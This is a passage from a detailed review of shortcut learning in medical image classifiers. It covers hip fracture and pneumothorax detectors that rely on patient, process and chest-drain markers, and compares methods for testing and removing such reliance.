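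Even so, unrecorded process cues are unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99. All the process variables together predicted fracture with an AUC of only 0.89 at Mount Sinai, where they had stronger links with fracture than at Adelaide. The Mount Sinai images came from wards, outpatient clinics and the emergency department, while every Adelaide test image came from the emergency department, so the Adelaide network had less variation in care to exploit. The Adelaide team had also excluded hips with metal implants, so their network could not score well by detecting hardware from an earlier repair.

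The two networks differed in many ways, and no experiment separates the effects of all these differences. Image resolution is an obvious candidate explanation. Gale and colleagues trained a small network to find the hip joint and crop the X-ray around it, which reduced an image of more than 3,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 without losing detail. The Mount Sinai team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 by 299. If their originals were about as large, a fracture line three pixels wide would have shrunk to a third of a pixel. Cropping also removes the edges of the image, where side markers and printed text usually are.

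But resolution is probably not the main reason. The Adelaide team also tried networks pretrained on other images, which required smaller inputs. These networks' AUC was only 0.035 lower, far too little to explain the gap between the two hospitals.

The fixed filters and the ten components look more damaging. Principal components keep whatever varies most between images, whether or not it relates to disease. At Mount Sinai, the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A hairline crack changes very few pixels, so this compression could easily discard it before the fracture model was fitted. The Adelaide network, by contrast, learned all its filters from hip X-rays. It also had to predict which part of the hip was broken, and knowing the scanner presumably helps little with that.

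The Adelaide network also had far more fractures to learn from, roughly 5,500 compared with 572, and much cleaner labels. Its developers combined radiology reports with surgical records, then had a radiologist review the cases where a partly trained network disagreed with the label. This raised label accuracy from about 95% to more than 99.9% and required expert review of only 7.4% of the dataset. At Mount Sinai, a program took the labels from the reports, and any fracture in the image counted as positive, even outside the hip.

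The small size of the matched set at Mount Sinai cannot explain the contrast. The true AUC there could be perhaps 0.58 or a little more, but not close to 0.99. The two results support a fairly narrow conclusion, that a network given simplified training on whole, shrunken X-rays can get all its measurable accuracy from patient and process cues, and that a network trained carefully for the same task need not. Badgeley and colleagues say that they simplified the training to compare many models, not to build the best one.

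The Adelaide network passed the matched test but still wasn't ready for use, because it had two problems that matching on age or department would not reveal. When Oakden-Rayner's team tested it on 81 hips from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold set in Adelaide it detected only 75.0% of fractures, down from 95.5%. The team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to get back above 95%. On a separate set of Adelaide images, the network misclassified half of the six hips with Paget's disease or severe deformity, compared with 2.5% of hips overall.

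### A simulated clinician

A radiologist who sees a model's output also knows things about the patient. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with naive Bayes, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. The simulation added patient and process facts to the image model's prediction, without accounting for whether the prediction already reflected them. For comparison, the team trained a joint model on the image and the same facts, so it could learn how they overlapped.

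| Information | Facts alone | Simulated clinician | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient facts, with or without the image | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and process facts, with or without the image | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The simulated clinician did better with the image model than without it, and only slightly worse than the joint model. Double counting could still do more harm than this small gap in AUC suggests, because it mainly distorts the probabilities, which AUC does not measure.

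Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture. Staff apply some marker to 60% of patients with fractures and 15% of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4. The model also detects an apparent crack in 60% of broken hips and 10% of intact ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. Assume that the marker and the crack are independent among patients with fractures, and also among those without. For a patient who has both:

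correct odds = 0.031 × 4 × 6 = 0.74, a probability of 43%

Now suppose the model uses the marker as well as the crack, so its output is worth a factor of 24. The doctor already knows about the marker and has multiplied the odds by 4. Taking the model's output as fresh evidence, the doctor multiplies by 24:

doctor's odds = 0.031 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 2.97, a probability of 75%

Of 100 such patients, the doctor expects 75 to have a fracture, but only 43 do. The same error affects the other patients, because the doctor also counts the absence of a marker twice.

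| Patient | Correct probability | With the marker counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and crack | 43% | 75% |
| Crack, no marker | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Marker, no crack | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Neither | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The second row is the most worrying. It covers patients whom staff did not suspect but whose X-ray shows something wrong, and a second opinion is most valuable for them. Double counting halves their estimated risk and ranks them below patients who have a marker and no crack. Yet the AUC over all patients falls only from 0.84 to 0.83, so the error would barely show in a study that reported only AUC.

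The Mount Sinai simulation only roughly approximates a doctor. Naive Bayes also treats the patient and process facts as independent of one another, but the department and the scanner are clearly related, so some of its small loss may have nothing to do with the image. Still, it is realistic to assume that clinicians make this kind of mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment that professional radiologists treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent.

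### What matching can and cannot prove

The fall to 0.52 is good evidence that the Mount Sinai network depended on the matched variables or on others closely related to them. We cannot tell which ones from this result, because the last step matched cases on the scanner, the department, the priority of the order and several other variables at once.

Passing a matched test is weaker evidence than failing one, since researchers can match only on what the hospital recorded. At Mount Sinai, the department was missing for about a third of the images, and the team merged all but the three most common technicians and radiologists into one category. Choosing the closest match for one case at a time can also use up good controls early. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* found that optimising all the matches together produced more and better pairs.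 Loose matching usually leaves some of the original association in place, which would tend to raise a shortcut model's AUC. Loose matching is therefore a poor explanation for the 0.52, but a serious concern whenever a model passes.

Matching can also remove information that a doctor would want a model to use. Bones thin with age, and thin bone is visible on an X-ray and makes a fracture more likely. When patients with and without fractures are matched by age in the test set, detecting thin bone improves a network's score much less. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* describes the same effect in blood markers, where matching on factors naturally connected to the outcome makes cases and controls look so alike that a valid marker appears to perform poorly.

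Statisticians had studied the problem before deep learning reached radiology. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, showed that matched data can give biased estimates of accuracy unless the analysis adjusts for the matching variables. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, measured the bias using simulations and data on critically ill patients. Matching made a marker look less accurate on its own than it was, and exaggerated what it added to known risk factors by a factor of 2 to 10. In some examples it reversed the order of two markers. The Mount Sinai network's estimated accuracy for patients like those in the original test set is therefore still 0.78. The 0.52 from matched cases does not estimate how well it would rank ordinary patients.

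The fully matched set also had older patients and more recent falls than the whole test set. The average age was 74 rather than 61, and 40% of the images came from patients with a recent fall, compared with 19%. An intact hip from an elderly patient who has fallen may well have arthritis or an old injury that resembles a fracture, which would make the test harder even for a detector that relied only on signs of fracture. *Causal Diagrams* warns that matching in case-control studies can introduce selection bias, which researchers have to correct in the analysis.

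A much larger study of COVID-19 shows both limits of matching. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that a model could detect the infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022), Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people in Britain with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive. Most were tested because they had symptoms. The best model had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set, but 0.619 after matching on age, gender and reported symptoms.

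Matching removed some real signal, because COVID-19 does cause coughs. The researchers chose to remove it anyway because people can report a cough without an AI model. They also could not treat the remaining 0.619 as proof that COVID-19 has a hidden sound, since it might come from unreported symptoms or from the rooms where people made the recordings.

They therefore also tested the audio's practical value on a test set that resembled the general population. A model that used only symptoms and demographic facts had an AUC of 0.757, and adding the audio raised it to 0.787. The audio alone reached 0.733. This comparison avoids much of the trouble with matching because it keeps the ordinary mix of patients and measures what the recording adds to facts already available. Badgeley's team had made a similar comparison and found that adding the image to the process variables brought no improvement.

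Newer tests go beyond balancing by reversing the link between confounder and disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) evaluates each method on the original test images, on a balanced set, and on an inverted set in which 95% of the images have combinations of label and confounder that were rare in training. A model that relies only slightly on the confounder may perform well on the balanced set and still fail on the inverted one.

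*DDxBasis* (2026) turns this into a single number for classifiers that, like the one at Mount Sinai, are built on a pretrained network with fixed filters. It computes one AUC using diseased cases from the group where the disease is rare and healthy cases from the group where it is common, and a second AUC using the reverse pairing. The gap is the second AUC minus the first. A model that used only the marker would have a gap of 1, and one that ignored it should have a gap near 0. For a chest X-ray classifier, with the direction of the exposure as the marker, the gap was 0.225.

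The gap for film rotation was 0.046, just under the researchers' preset limit of 0.05. Rotation leaves black corners on the film, an obvious possible cue, so the researchers filled them in to match the film's border. The gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, so something about the rotated films other than the corners was responsible.

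## Chest drains and collapsed lungs: when the treatment gives the answer, 2017 to 2024

Badgeley and colleagues could match patients on the scanner and the department because the hospital had recorded both. The NIH chest X-rays came with no record of chest drains, so a radiologist had to look through the images before anyone could test a model on patients without drains.

A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, that lets the lung collapse partly or completely. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* warns that some forms can end in respiratory and cardiovascular failure if untreated. In a tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous kind, trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe towards the other lung. According to Medscape's *Pneumothorax Imaging*, doctors start with a chest X-ray because it is quick and cheap, although a CT scan is much better at finding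 small cases.

A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube placed between the ribs to let the air out so the lung can expand again. Staff then take more X-rays to check the lung and the tube. They already know that these patients have a pneumothorax, so an alert gives them no new information, but it could save the life of a patient whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed.

A lung can collapse again after treatment with a chest drain. *A national evaluation of intercostal chest drain removal strategies* covered 791 admissions at 27 centres, and the pneumothorax came back within 30 days in 13.0% of them. A model could help these patients if it could distinguish a lung that had collapsed again from one that had healed, which it could not do by detecting the drain alone.

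### Fifty X-rays labelled pneumothorax

In December 2017 the Adelaide radiologist Oakden-Rayner, who also worked on the hip fracture studies, published a blog post about problems with the NIH dataset. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reproduces one of the post's figures, a set of X-rays with wrong or doubtful labels. Oakden-Rayner (2019) made a fuller inspection in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, comparing 50 randomly chosen images from each disease class with their labels.

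In the pneumothorax class, 80% of the images showed a chest drain. The lung often no longer looked collapsed, probably because the drain had worked. A program had taken the labels from radiologists' reports, and a patient with a drain in place can still count as having a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner asked what a model could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

Repeated imaging probably explains part of the 80%. Patients with more than one X-ray account for 84% of the images in the NIH collection, and many of them were probably in intensive care and X-rayed daily. If a patient had one X-ray before the drain was inserted and four with it in place, 80% of that patient's images would show a drain.

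The labels were correct for 90% of the pneumothorax images overall, but for only 60% of those without a drain. If ten of the 50 images had no drain, the 60% is based on six correct labels out of ten, so it is very imprecise.

### A good average and a poor subgroup

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, described how this can make a model perform poorly on an unlabelled subgroup while a good average score hides the failure. This problem is called hidden stratification. The full paper, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and Ré, appeared in 2020, and Oakden-Rayner (2021) reprinted it in the doctoral thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*.

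The team used Zech's reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain. The last column below uses a threshold at which the network wrongly flags half of the patients without pneumothorax.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Cases missed |
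|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 6% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 1% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 15% |

The overall AUC closely matched the published figure for this kind of network, so a team that repeated only the standard test would have found nothing wrong.

Reviewing errors depends on somebody noticing a pattern. The researchers also tried listing the subgroups in advance, which works only for subgroups that somebody has thought of. Using this method, they found that the Adelaide hip network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

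Their other method used a program to sort the pneumothorax cases into clusters, based on the network's internal representation of each image. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The method helped little on a collection of arm X-rays, where the network detected metal implants well (AUC 0.98) and joint degeneration poorly (0.76). The clusters barely separated images with either finding from the rest.

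The 2020 paper says that patients with drains are at "almost no risk" of harm from the pneumothorax, whereas the 2019 version said "much less risk". The earlier wording seems more accurate, given the 13% recurrence rate. With either wording, the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

### How much of the gap comes from drains

Label errors could account for a large part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.77. Suppose that 40% of the undrained images labelled pneumothorax do not show one, as the small inspection suggested, and that the test used those labels. Even a perfect detector would rank the mislabelled images no better than chance against the other negative images:

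AUC = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

The measured 0.77 is not far below that. Calculating backwards from it gives an AUC of (0.77 − 0.20)/0.6, or 0.95, on the correctly labelled undrained cases, which would leave no gap. This estimate is probably too high, because an image wrongly labelled as pneumothorax may well resemble one, and would then score higher than an ordinary negative. If 80% of the undrained labels were correct, the same calculation would give 0.84. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected better results on drained cases partly because those labels were more accurate.

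The 80% figure for drains is also uncertain. If all three AUCs used the same negative images, the overall AUC should be an average of the other two, weighted by the shares of cases with and without drains. If 80% of cases had drains, it would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit much better.

Another possibility is that undrained pneumothoraces are smaller and harder to see. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence* describes a collection built to separate the effects of size and drains. It contains 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of whom had a pneumothorax. Radiological annotations give the size of each pneumothorax and whether there was a tube.

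*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports a test of CheXNet on pneumothoraces grouped by size. CheXNet performed poorly on cases without chest drains in every size group, and notably better as the share of cases with drains increased, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Label errors are also a less likely explanation, because somebody had to see each pneumothorax to grade its size. On a separate set of X-rays, CheXNet did worse than the consensus of junior doctors who were not training in radiology.

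### Drain labels from people without medical training

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the drain test with networks trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned what drains look like and labelled images independently. They discussed disagreements and discarded any image they still couldn't agree on. For the NIH test images, the team used Oakden-Rayner's labels.

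Each test set had 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the negative images had drains. The test sets differed only in the share of pneumothorax cases with drains. The table gives AUCs averaged over three random choices of training images.

| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | 4,000 training images, CheXpert test | 24,000 training images, CheXpert test | 24,000 training images, NIH test |
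|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Training on six times as many images improved every result on CheXpert but narrowed the gap between drained and undrained cases only from 0.10 to 0.08. On the NIH images, the gap was 0.16. The pneumothorax labels still came from reports, so errors among the undrained cases may again have contributed to the gap. Because no negative image had a drain, the experiment could not show whether a drain raises the score of a patient without pneumothorax.

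The same research group then labelled far more images, as Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) describe in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two of the researchers, neither with a medical background, examined 3,709 NIH images labelled pneumothorax and kept the 3,543 for which both were certain whether there was a drain. They also labelled four types of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, another public collection. Their drain labels agreed fairly well with the existing PadChest labels (a kappa of 0.72).

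A network trained on the NIH drain labels detected drains with an AUC of 0.92 on images labelled by non-experts, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets that Oakden-Rayner had labelled. It recognised drains about as an expert would, at least in images clear enough to label confidently. By contrast, different sets of pneumonia labels for the same NIH images hardly agreed. The marker may therefore be easier to label than the disease, and a developer can make a first check for reliance on drains without having a radiologist label every image. Cheplygina and colleagues still insist on reliable labels and expert involvement for any final evaluation.

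### Drains, ECG wires and the gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. Breast shadows did not seem to explain the difference. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found in *Slicing Through Bias* that chest drains might explain it.

They used an automatic search for subgroups, similar to the clustering in the hidden stratification paper. A program groups images by the network's internal representation, handling diseased and healthy cases separately, and ranks the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. A person then has to look at the best and worst groups to work out what distinguishes them.

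Using the non-expert labels, Olesen and colleagues found that 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with pneumothorax in the NIH images had drains, far below Oakden-Rayner's 80%. The annotators had excluded the patients whose images Oakden-Rayner had labelled, which may explain some of the difference. The team also warns that non-expert labels may be wrong or unrepresentative.

In CheXpert, about half of both men and women with pneumothorax had drains. But among patients without pneumothorax, who may need drains for other reasons, 23.0% of men had one, compared with 14.7% of women. A model that detected only drains would therefore have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, regardless of any differences in their lungs.

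In both collections, the networks gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, even among patients without pneumothorax. Jiménez-Sánchez's team could not have seen this in their test. A tube may also raise the score because it resembles the thin edge of a collapsed lung. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists tubes, skin folds and the edges of ribs among the common causes of false alarms.

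On CheXpert test images with the usual mix of drains, AUC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains contributed to the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap disappeared. Olesen and colleagues mention the patients' other illnesses as another possible explanation, because these also differed between the best- and worst-predicted groups of NIH images. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had also found generally higher AUCs for women in tests where either all or none of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so drains are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

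The search also suggested a new shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. The researchers checked 100 images from each of four groups for ECG wires, which staff attach to the chest to monitor the heart.

| Group of images | Share with ECG wires |
|---|---|
| Atelectasis, best predictions | 99% |
| Atelectasis, worst predictions | 50% |
| No atelectasis, best predictions | 10% |
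| No atelectasis, worst predictions | 95% |

One would expect this pattern if the network used wires as a sign of atelectasis. But the program selected these groups because they were extreme, and wires may appear alongside other signs of serious illness. The team did not repeat the test with wires equally common in men and women, so the proposed link to the sex gap in atelectasis is still a hypothesis.

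### A commercial system that passed

The best evidence that a model can avoid the problem comes from Annalise CXR, a commercial system. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray studies from Australian clinics and a Boston hospital. Their results for simple pneumothorax, the kind without a shift of the heart and windpipe, were:

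| Subgroup | Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 166 | 0.981 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 |
| No fracture or rib removal | 130 | 0.979 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 |

Detecting drains could not have contributed to the AUC of 0.986 (95% confidence interval 0.979 to 0.992), because Seah and colleagues removed every patient with a drain from that subgroup, with or without pneumothorax. For tension pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.998 in patients without drains, although only 39 of them had the condition.

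Annalise CXR was trained to report 124 findings, including drains as a separate finding, whereas the NIH collection has 14 disease labels and none for drains. A network trained on labels for both drains and collapsed lungs has to distinguish a drain with a collapsed lung from a drain without one. Seah and colleagues credit this comprehensive labelling for the result. They point out that AUC fell most for patient position, the only subgroup characteristic not among the 124 findings. They add that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could explain the drop just as well.

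The study did not train the same network with and without a drain label, so it cannot show that the extra labels improved the result. Better test labels must explain some of the difference from the NIH result. Three chest radiologists read every case and could consult earlier and later images and any CT reports. Their readings should have removed many of the errors that made undrained NIH cases look so difficult. Other developers have tried marking the location of the disease in the training images.

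Annalise.ai, which sells the system, funded the work, and nine of the eleven researchers were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the two who declared no competing interests. The company stood to benefit from a good result, but the team chose a demanding subgroup and reported how many cases it contained. A more important limitation is that the test images came from the same population as the training images. Seah and colleagues call for tests elsewhere and for prospective studies.

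### Patients whom nobody has treated

An average score combines a model's ability to recognise a pneumothorax that staff have already treated with its ability to find one that they have missed. In a hypothetical example, a model detects 98% of drained cases and 50% of undrained ones. If 80% of the cases in a test set have drains, its overall sensitivity is 88%. If the hospital adds follow-up X-rays and that share rises to 90%, sensitivity rises to 93%, although the model is no better. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, the model would miss half of the cases.

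A model meant to alert staff to a pneumothorax should therefore be judged on X-rays taken before treatment. The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists current and former chest tubes among the patient characteristics in its description of pneumothorax detection as a task for AI. Former tubes matter because an X-ray taken after staff have removed a drain looks untreated, but the diagnosis is already known. Dropping every image with a visible drain would leave these patients in the test set. A better test set would use each patient's first X-ray with a pneumothorax and include cases that the original radiologist missed but later images or a CT scan revealed.

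Subgroup tests have the same limitation as matching, because hospitals often do not record the characteristic that matters. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard approach of dividing test data by recorded categories cannot detect a weakness linked to anything unrecorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar point about the information developers can most easily get. For example, a breakdown by age and sex would have shown the gap between men and women in CheXpert, but not its connection with drains.

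The subgroup also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 65 undrained cases, as in the Annalise test, a measured sensitivity of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 94%.

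## Attempts to remove the markers, 2019 to 2026

Researchers have tried to stop models from relying on drains, ink and other workflow markers. They have hidden the marker in the image, changed the mix of training cases, shown the network where the disease is, or trained it so that its internal features no longer reveal the marker. Most of these methods work only on markers already identified, and researchers disagree about whether to remove information about the marker from a model at all.

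### Covering and cropping

In 2021 Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and colleagues tested whether covering the side markers and radiographers' labels on X-rays would help a network separate normal from abnormal images of the arm and hand. They trained three networks of the same design, using 40,561 images from a Stanford collection, according to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*.

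| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original images | 0.844 |
| Labels covered with a black box | 0.857 |
| Labels alone, cut out of the images | 0.638 |

A radiologist also examined heatmaps for 500 test images. The network trained on the original images focused on the labels in 89% of the test images. With the labels covered, the network focused on bones and other anatomy in 91%.

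Hiding the labels slightly raised the AUC on images from the same collection, even though the labels alone predicted abnormality better than chance. The network may have learned more about bones when it had no labels to learn from. The experiment doesn't show which aspect of the labels was informative. A black box over a label still shows the label's position and size, and Bissoto's experiments with hidden moles showed that a covering rectangle can itself be informative. In Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), Yi recommends that developers record such marks when they assemble a dataset and consider covering them.

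Cropping works best when the mark is well away from the disease, as in the Heidelberg experiment, where removing the ink eliminated most of the false alarms. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, point out that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping to avoid losing important information, which makes it slow and expensive. Hair, gel bubbles and rulers can also lie on top of the lesion. Cropping also cannot remove a hospital's image style, which Zech's network could recognise from most of the small squares in an X-ray.

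Drains are difficult to crop out because they end inside the chest. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that finds the lungs, then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. The program has a separate output for drains and performed about equally well on images with and without them. The team used it to find real cases that had been missed in a large collection of X-rays.

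### Changing the mix of training cases

Rebalancing leaves the markers in the images but makes them useless for predicting the disease. Suppose 500 of 1,000 training images show a disease, and the marker appears in 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. Then 475 diseased images have the marker and 25 don't, while 25 healthy images have it and 475 don't. A developer can include each of the 50 exceptions 19 times, so that the marker is equally common in diseased and healthy images.

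*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tested rebalancing on Stanford chest X-rays. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the researchers selected the training images so that the patient's sex agreed with the label in 95% of them. On a test set with that link reversed, the AUC was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.84 after rebalancing.

Rebalancing requires a marker label for every training image. It also requires exceptions, which are images that show the marker without the disease or the disease without the marker. The COVID-19 collections with separate sources for positive and negative cases had none. If there are only a few exceptions, a network may memorise those patients. Generated images might supply more. The program *RoentMod*, for example, adds signs of a chosen disease to an existing X-ray, and its developers have trained a network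 on the altered images.

### Outlining the disease

Another approach is to train the network on the location of the disease as well as its presence. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, did this for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In each training image that showed a pneumothorax, medical students and radiologists outlined the pocket of air, and expert radiologists verified the outlines. One part of the network learned to draw the edge of the collapsed lung, and another part used the result to estimate the probability of pneumothorax.

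The team compared two versions of the system on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. The earlier version had outlines for 47% of its 4,992 pneumothorax cases, and the final version had outlines for all 3,993 of its cases. The AUCs below are for patients with a pneumothorax on one side only.

| Pneumothorax cases | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
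| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The performance gap between drained and undrained cases shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, mainly because the final version was much better at detecting undrained cases. The researchers also set a harder test, which was to distinguish patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The earlier version did no better than guessing, while the final version did significantly better, at least when the lung was more than 1 cm from the chest wall. The effect of drains remained strongest for smaller pneumothoraces, perhaps because many of them had been too small to outline for training.

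The improvement cannot be credited to the outlines alone, because the team also changed the training data. The final version no longer used any pneumothorax labels extracted from reports, and 58% of its training images came from new clinical sites, including a small number from the test hospital. The earlier version had outlines for almost half of its cases, but its AUC was lower than the 0.778 achieved by the best established network without outlines. A fair test would be to train the same network on the same images with and without outlines.

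The main advantage of outlining is that it doesn't require knowing what the marker is. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that it might also protect against markers nobody has noticed, though they tested only drains. Outlining is laborious and hard for networks to learn. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained models, which detected pneumothorax well in images with a drain and failed in images without one. They outlined it poorly in both. Their best score for overlap with the correct outline was 0.478 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.961 for outlines of the heart.

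### Unlearning a marker

Adversarial unlearning changes how the network represents an image. The early layers, called the feature extractor, turn the image into a list of numbers, which a final part called a head uses to predict the disease. For unlearning, developers add a second head that tries to predict the marker from the same numbers. Training makes this head as accurate as possible, but adjusts the feature extractor in the opposite direction, so that it lowers:

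disease loss − λ × marker loss

The constant λ sets how much weight the marker gets. If the method works, the numbers still distinguish melanomas from moles but no longer show whether the image contained a ruler.

Bissoto and colleagues tried this in 2020 with seven marker heads, one for each artefact they had labelled in skin images. To test it, they built "trap sets", which exaggerate the artefacts' links with malignancy, in opposite directions for the training and test images. A network that relies on the artefacts will do well in training and badly on the test. They also tested the networks on images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. The results below are for one network design, ResNet18.

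| Training method | Trap test AUC | Atlas, dermoscopic images | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Lesion's surroundings replaced by an average | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| Unlearning seven artefacts | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Unlearning raised the AUC on the trap test only to about chance. Replacing the surroundings did better on that test but slightly worse on the Atlas images, possibly because it also removed useful skin around the lesion. Unlearning improved results on both kinds of Atlas image, which is encouraging because those images are closer to what a new clinic would supply than a deliberately reversed test set is.

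The researchers then tried a larger training set of 25,331 images with automatic artefact labels, attached the marker heads at different depths of a larger network, and made the heads deeper. None of this helped, and they concluded that current methods were not ready for the task.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei objected that some of the seven heads might have interfered with one another, so they tackled one marker at a time. They first deliberately increased the bias in their training data. For the ink experiment, they removed every harmless lesion with ink and added 20 altered copies of each malignant one, which gave their network roughly the same bias as the commercial product tested in Heidelberg. They did much the same for rulers, then tested the networks on the 130 Heidelberg lesions, with and without each marker.

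The table compares three unlearning methods. Bissoto's team used one of them, gradient reversal. The confusion method trains the feature extractor until the marker head gives equal probabilities to "marker" and "no marker", and the hybrid combines both methods.

| Training method | AUC without ink | AUC with ink | AUC without rulers | AUC with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
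| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method for ink recovered about 60% of the AUC lost to it, and a different method recovered about 75% of the AUC lost to rulers. Neither reduced AUC on unmarked images. These results are much better than the trap-set result, but the task was also easier because it involved only one marker, which the researchers had planted and labelled. A developer could not have known which method to choose before seeing the test results.

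Unlearning the type of camera had even less predictable effects. The researchers used image size as a stand-in for camera type and tested the networks on five sets of images. The confusion method raised the AUC of a ResNeXt-101 network on one set of ordinary photographs from 0.768 to 0.857, but it lowered the AUC of a similar network, ResNet-101, on all five sets.

### Separating disease features from marker features

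Feature separation, or disentanglement, divides the network's internal numbers into two parts, one to predict the disease and one to predict the marker. A penalty during training discourages statistical dependence between the parts, so that information about the marker ends up only in the second part.

The 2026 benchmark compared three ways of calculating this penalty. Distance correlation is high when images that differ a lot in one part also tend to differ a lot in the other. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, and estimating it takes an extra network. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distribution of values in the two parts. It seems a weak choice, because two identical parts would have zero discrepancy even if both contained the marker.

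The researchers tested each penalty with and without rebalancing, and compared the results with those of adversarial unlearning. Besides the chest X-rays, they used retinal scans. The task there was to find drusen, a type of deposit, and the marker was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. In both cases the marker agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple program could identify the patient's sex from the numbers used to detect fluid. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

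| Method | AUC, chest X-rays (inverted test) | AUC, retinal scans (inverted test) | Sex still identifiable | Training time, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Adversarial unlearning and rebalancing | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
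| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 min |

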